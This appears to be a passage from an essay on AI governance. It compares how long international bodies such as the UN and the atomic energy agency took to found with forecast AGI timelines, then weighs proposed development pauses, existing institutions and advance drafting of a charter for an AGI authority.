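The bodies with more intrusive powers took longer. The chemical weapons organisation can inspect private factories, and governments argued for years about how it should do so. The atomic agency opened in under four years but did not begin comprehensive inspections until the 1970s, after a second treaty had required most countries to accept them. An institution that owned an AGI and searched for hidden copies would have more power than either.

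### What governments settled before San Francisco

American officials had done much of the work on the United Nations before the public proposal, which makes its creation look faster than it was. *Research note on the UN Charter*, a rough study by van der Merwe and Hadshar based on 20 hours of research, traces that work to 1939, when Leo Pasvolsky began planning a new organisation at the US State Department. The work stalled and resumed in early 1942. A subcommittee then met 45 times in nine months, and President Roosevelt had a preliminary draft in March 1943.

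By the end of that year the American draft had the main parts of today's organisation: a small council for security, an assembly of all members, a secretariat and a court. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and China agreed on a more detailed version at Dumbarton Oaks between August and October 1944. When delegates from 50 countries met in San Francisco in April 1945, only a few details remained, and they had two months to resolve them. Counting from early 1942, the United Nations took nearly four years to set up, about as long as the atomic agency.

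MacAskill describes the charter as almost wholly American. Van der Merwe and Hadshar give Britain a larger role, because British officials let the Americans take the credit to keep the support of American voters. The other great powers wrote very little of it. Campaign groups that the State Department had chosen for their views won a mention of education, a commission on human rights and a formal role for non-governmental organisations, but the governments ignored them on security and the veto.

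The UN veto was almost inevitable. Stalin demanded one at Yalta in February 1945, and the US Congress insisted on it too. The lack of a veto had helped keep the United States out of the League of Nations. During the charter negotiations, the four powers could even veto amendments from smaller countries. France got its permanent seat largely because Churchill wanted another European power to balance the Americans, and the French had to be persuaded to take it.

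The same logic would apply to an AGI institution, since a country that can make the institution useless by staying out can dictate its terms for joining. Today both the United States and China are in that position. Christoph's plan to deny every country a veto would probably fail, because either of them could demand one as a condition of joining.

Delegates signed the UN Charter on 26 June 1945. The United States tested the first atomic bomb 20 days later, and hardly anybody in San Francisco had known about it. Within a year, Baruch was trying to exclude atomic weapons from the veto that the great powers had just secured. Amending the charter requires the approval of two thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Members have amended it only five times, always to make room for more countries.

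The founders also had advantages that the United States and China lack. They were wartime allies, and they had learned from the League's failure what to avoid.

### The time available

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasts had barely changed. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, still gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. On 10 November, Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues all predicted that such a researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also put the chance of AI that could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress was the biggest reason they changed their forecasts.

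The forecast moved by more than a year in three months and could move back just as fast. Even under the forecasters' most aggressive model, an acceleration this large by November had less than a 4 per cent chance, and they have not worked out why the model was wrong. Their simpler methods give dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028. The poor results on Epoch AI's office tasks are a reason to expect the later dates.

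Still, counting on a delay would be rash. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that professional forecasters, AI researchers and the public had all expected too little progress. Only company leaders had mostly been too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months.

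From the start of December 2026 to the end of 2027 is 13 months. If governments proposed an AGI institution today and worked as fast as the UN's founders did after their public declaration, it would open in December 2028.

Pauses are supposed to fill this gap, but those that companies have adopted or proposed are short. Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei announced the delay in a sequel to his September essay on slowing down.

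Amodei pointed out that six weeks is a long time in a race this close, but the delay does not stop Anthropic's other research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have used the time for later stages anyway, which outsiders cannot easily check.

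Amodei also wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, at least initially, before a company may use a much more capable new model to improve its successors. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version.

| Measure | Delay to superhuman AI researchers | Delay to AI that automates nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait throughout | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

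These are Lifland's median estimates, with wide uncertainty. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to look further ahead and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are so short because researchers keep using the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

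Five extra months would extend the 13 months to 18, still short of the 24 the United Nations needed. MacAskill's pause would halt all frontier development, so each month of it should add about a month, but his convention would have only the length of the pause to negotiate.

Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He and his colleagues want American companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that they are serious, and the government then to negotiate. If China refused, the companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

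Amodei thinks a full pause is infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build AI first. But he also thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. Mowshowitz (2026) endorses this view in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

Their disagreement points to a problem with the handover. A pause long enough to set up a new institution would have to include China. By the time the two countries had agreed on such a pause and how to verify it, they would have settled many of the questions the handover was meant to postpone.

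### The bodies that already exist

Using an existing organisation could save time, but none has suitable powers. The General Assembly appointed the 40 experts on the UN's scientific panel in February 2026, over American objections. They summarise research on AI's risks and opportunities, but their mandate bars them from prescribing policy. Governments and others discuss how to govern AI in the UN's global dialogue, which excludes military uses. Neither body can inspect a data centre, order a developer to stop or take custody of a model.

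The world AI cooperation organisation that China proposed in 2025 would not fill the gap. Premier Li Qiang presented it as a way to coordinate rules and spread the benefits of AI, especially to developing countries. Neither purpose requires the power to inspect laboratories, and the United States would be unlikely to give its best system to an organisation based in Shanghai.

National institutes have more of the necessary skills. The British and American institutes, which tested Kimi K3 together, could help a panel judge whether a system had crossed a threshold, and could lend staff to a new authority. But they answer to their own governments, and the Chinese government would not accept two Western agencies as neutral judges.

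### The same clock for joint creation

Joint creation has an earlier deadline than a handover, because the partners must reach an agreement and still have time to build. The International Space Station took seven years from Russia's invitation to its first crew. If the AI Futures Project's November forecasts are right, a joint AGI project that took as long would open long after someone else had built AGI. Its members would then have to persuade that developer to hand over its completed system, as in the handover route.

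A design like OpenSeek could start sooner, since it would merge laboratories that already have staff, chips and models. A halt would help more, because a working one could push the deadline back by years. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would give members 120 days to put their large chip clusters under inspection. Getting the United States and China to sign it would take longer, and their dialogue has so far produced only a promise to talk about incidents.

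An unfinished joint project would be more useful than an unfinished handover authority, though. If AGI arrived when the joint project was half ready, the partners would at least have inspectors, some shared equipment and engineers who knew each other, whereas a handover authority that existed only on paper would have none of these.

### Drafting a charter now

Both routes would benefit from having a text ready for governments to use in a crisis. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* recommends working out the best version of a project in advance in case political sentiment changes suddenly. Pasvolsky's draft is a good precedent, and so is the Bretton Woods conference of July 1944. The conference settled the terms of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in three weeks, but British and American economists had been working on rival plans since the early 1940s.

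Drafting a charter in advance would take little effort, and it could deal with problems that a one-month convention would have no time to solve. Drafters could tie the trigger to several abilities instead of the word "AGI", and say what happens when a second company finishes. But they could not know which company would be first or what its system could do, and the atomic bomb shows how soon events can overtake a charter. An expiry date, like the one in Intelsat's interim terms, would make mistakes easier to correct.

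But a finished draft treaty shortens only the negotiations. Governments still have to ratify the treaty after they sign it, which took four months for the UN Charter, nine months for the International Atomic Energy Agency's statute and more than four years for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The International Monetary Fund, agreed in 1944, did not begin lending until 1947. Even the fastest of these ratifications would take longer than MacAskill's pause or an American lead of only a few months.

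To be ready in time, governments would have to ratify the charter, hire the staff and prepare the data centres before anyone had built AGI, leaving only the transfer for later. They would then do most of their hard bargaining based on a forecast, which a handover was supposed to let them avoid.
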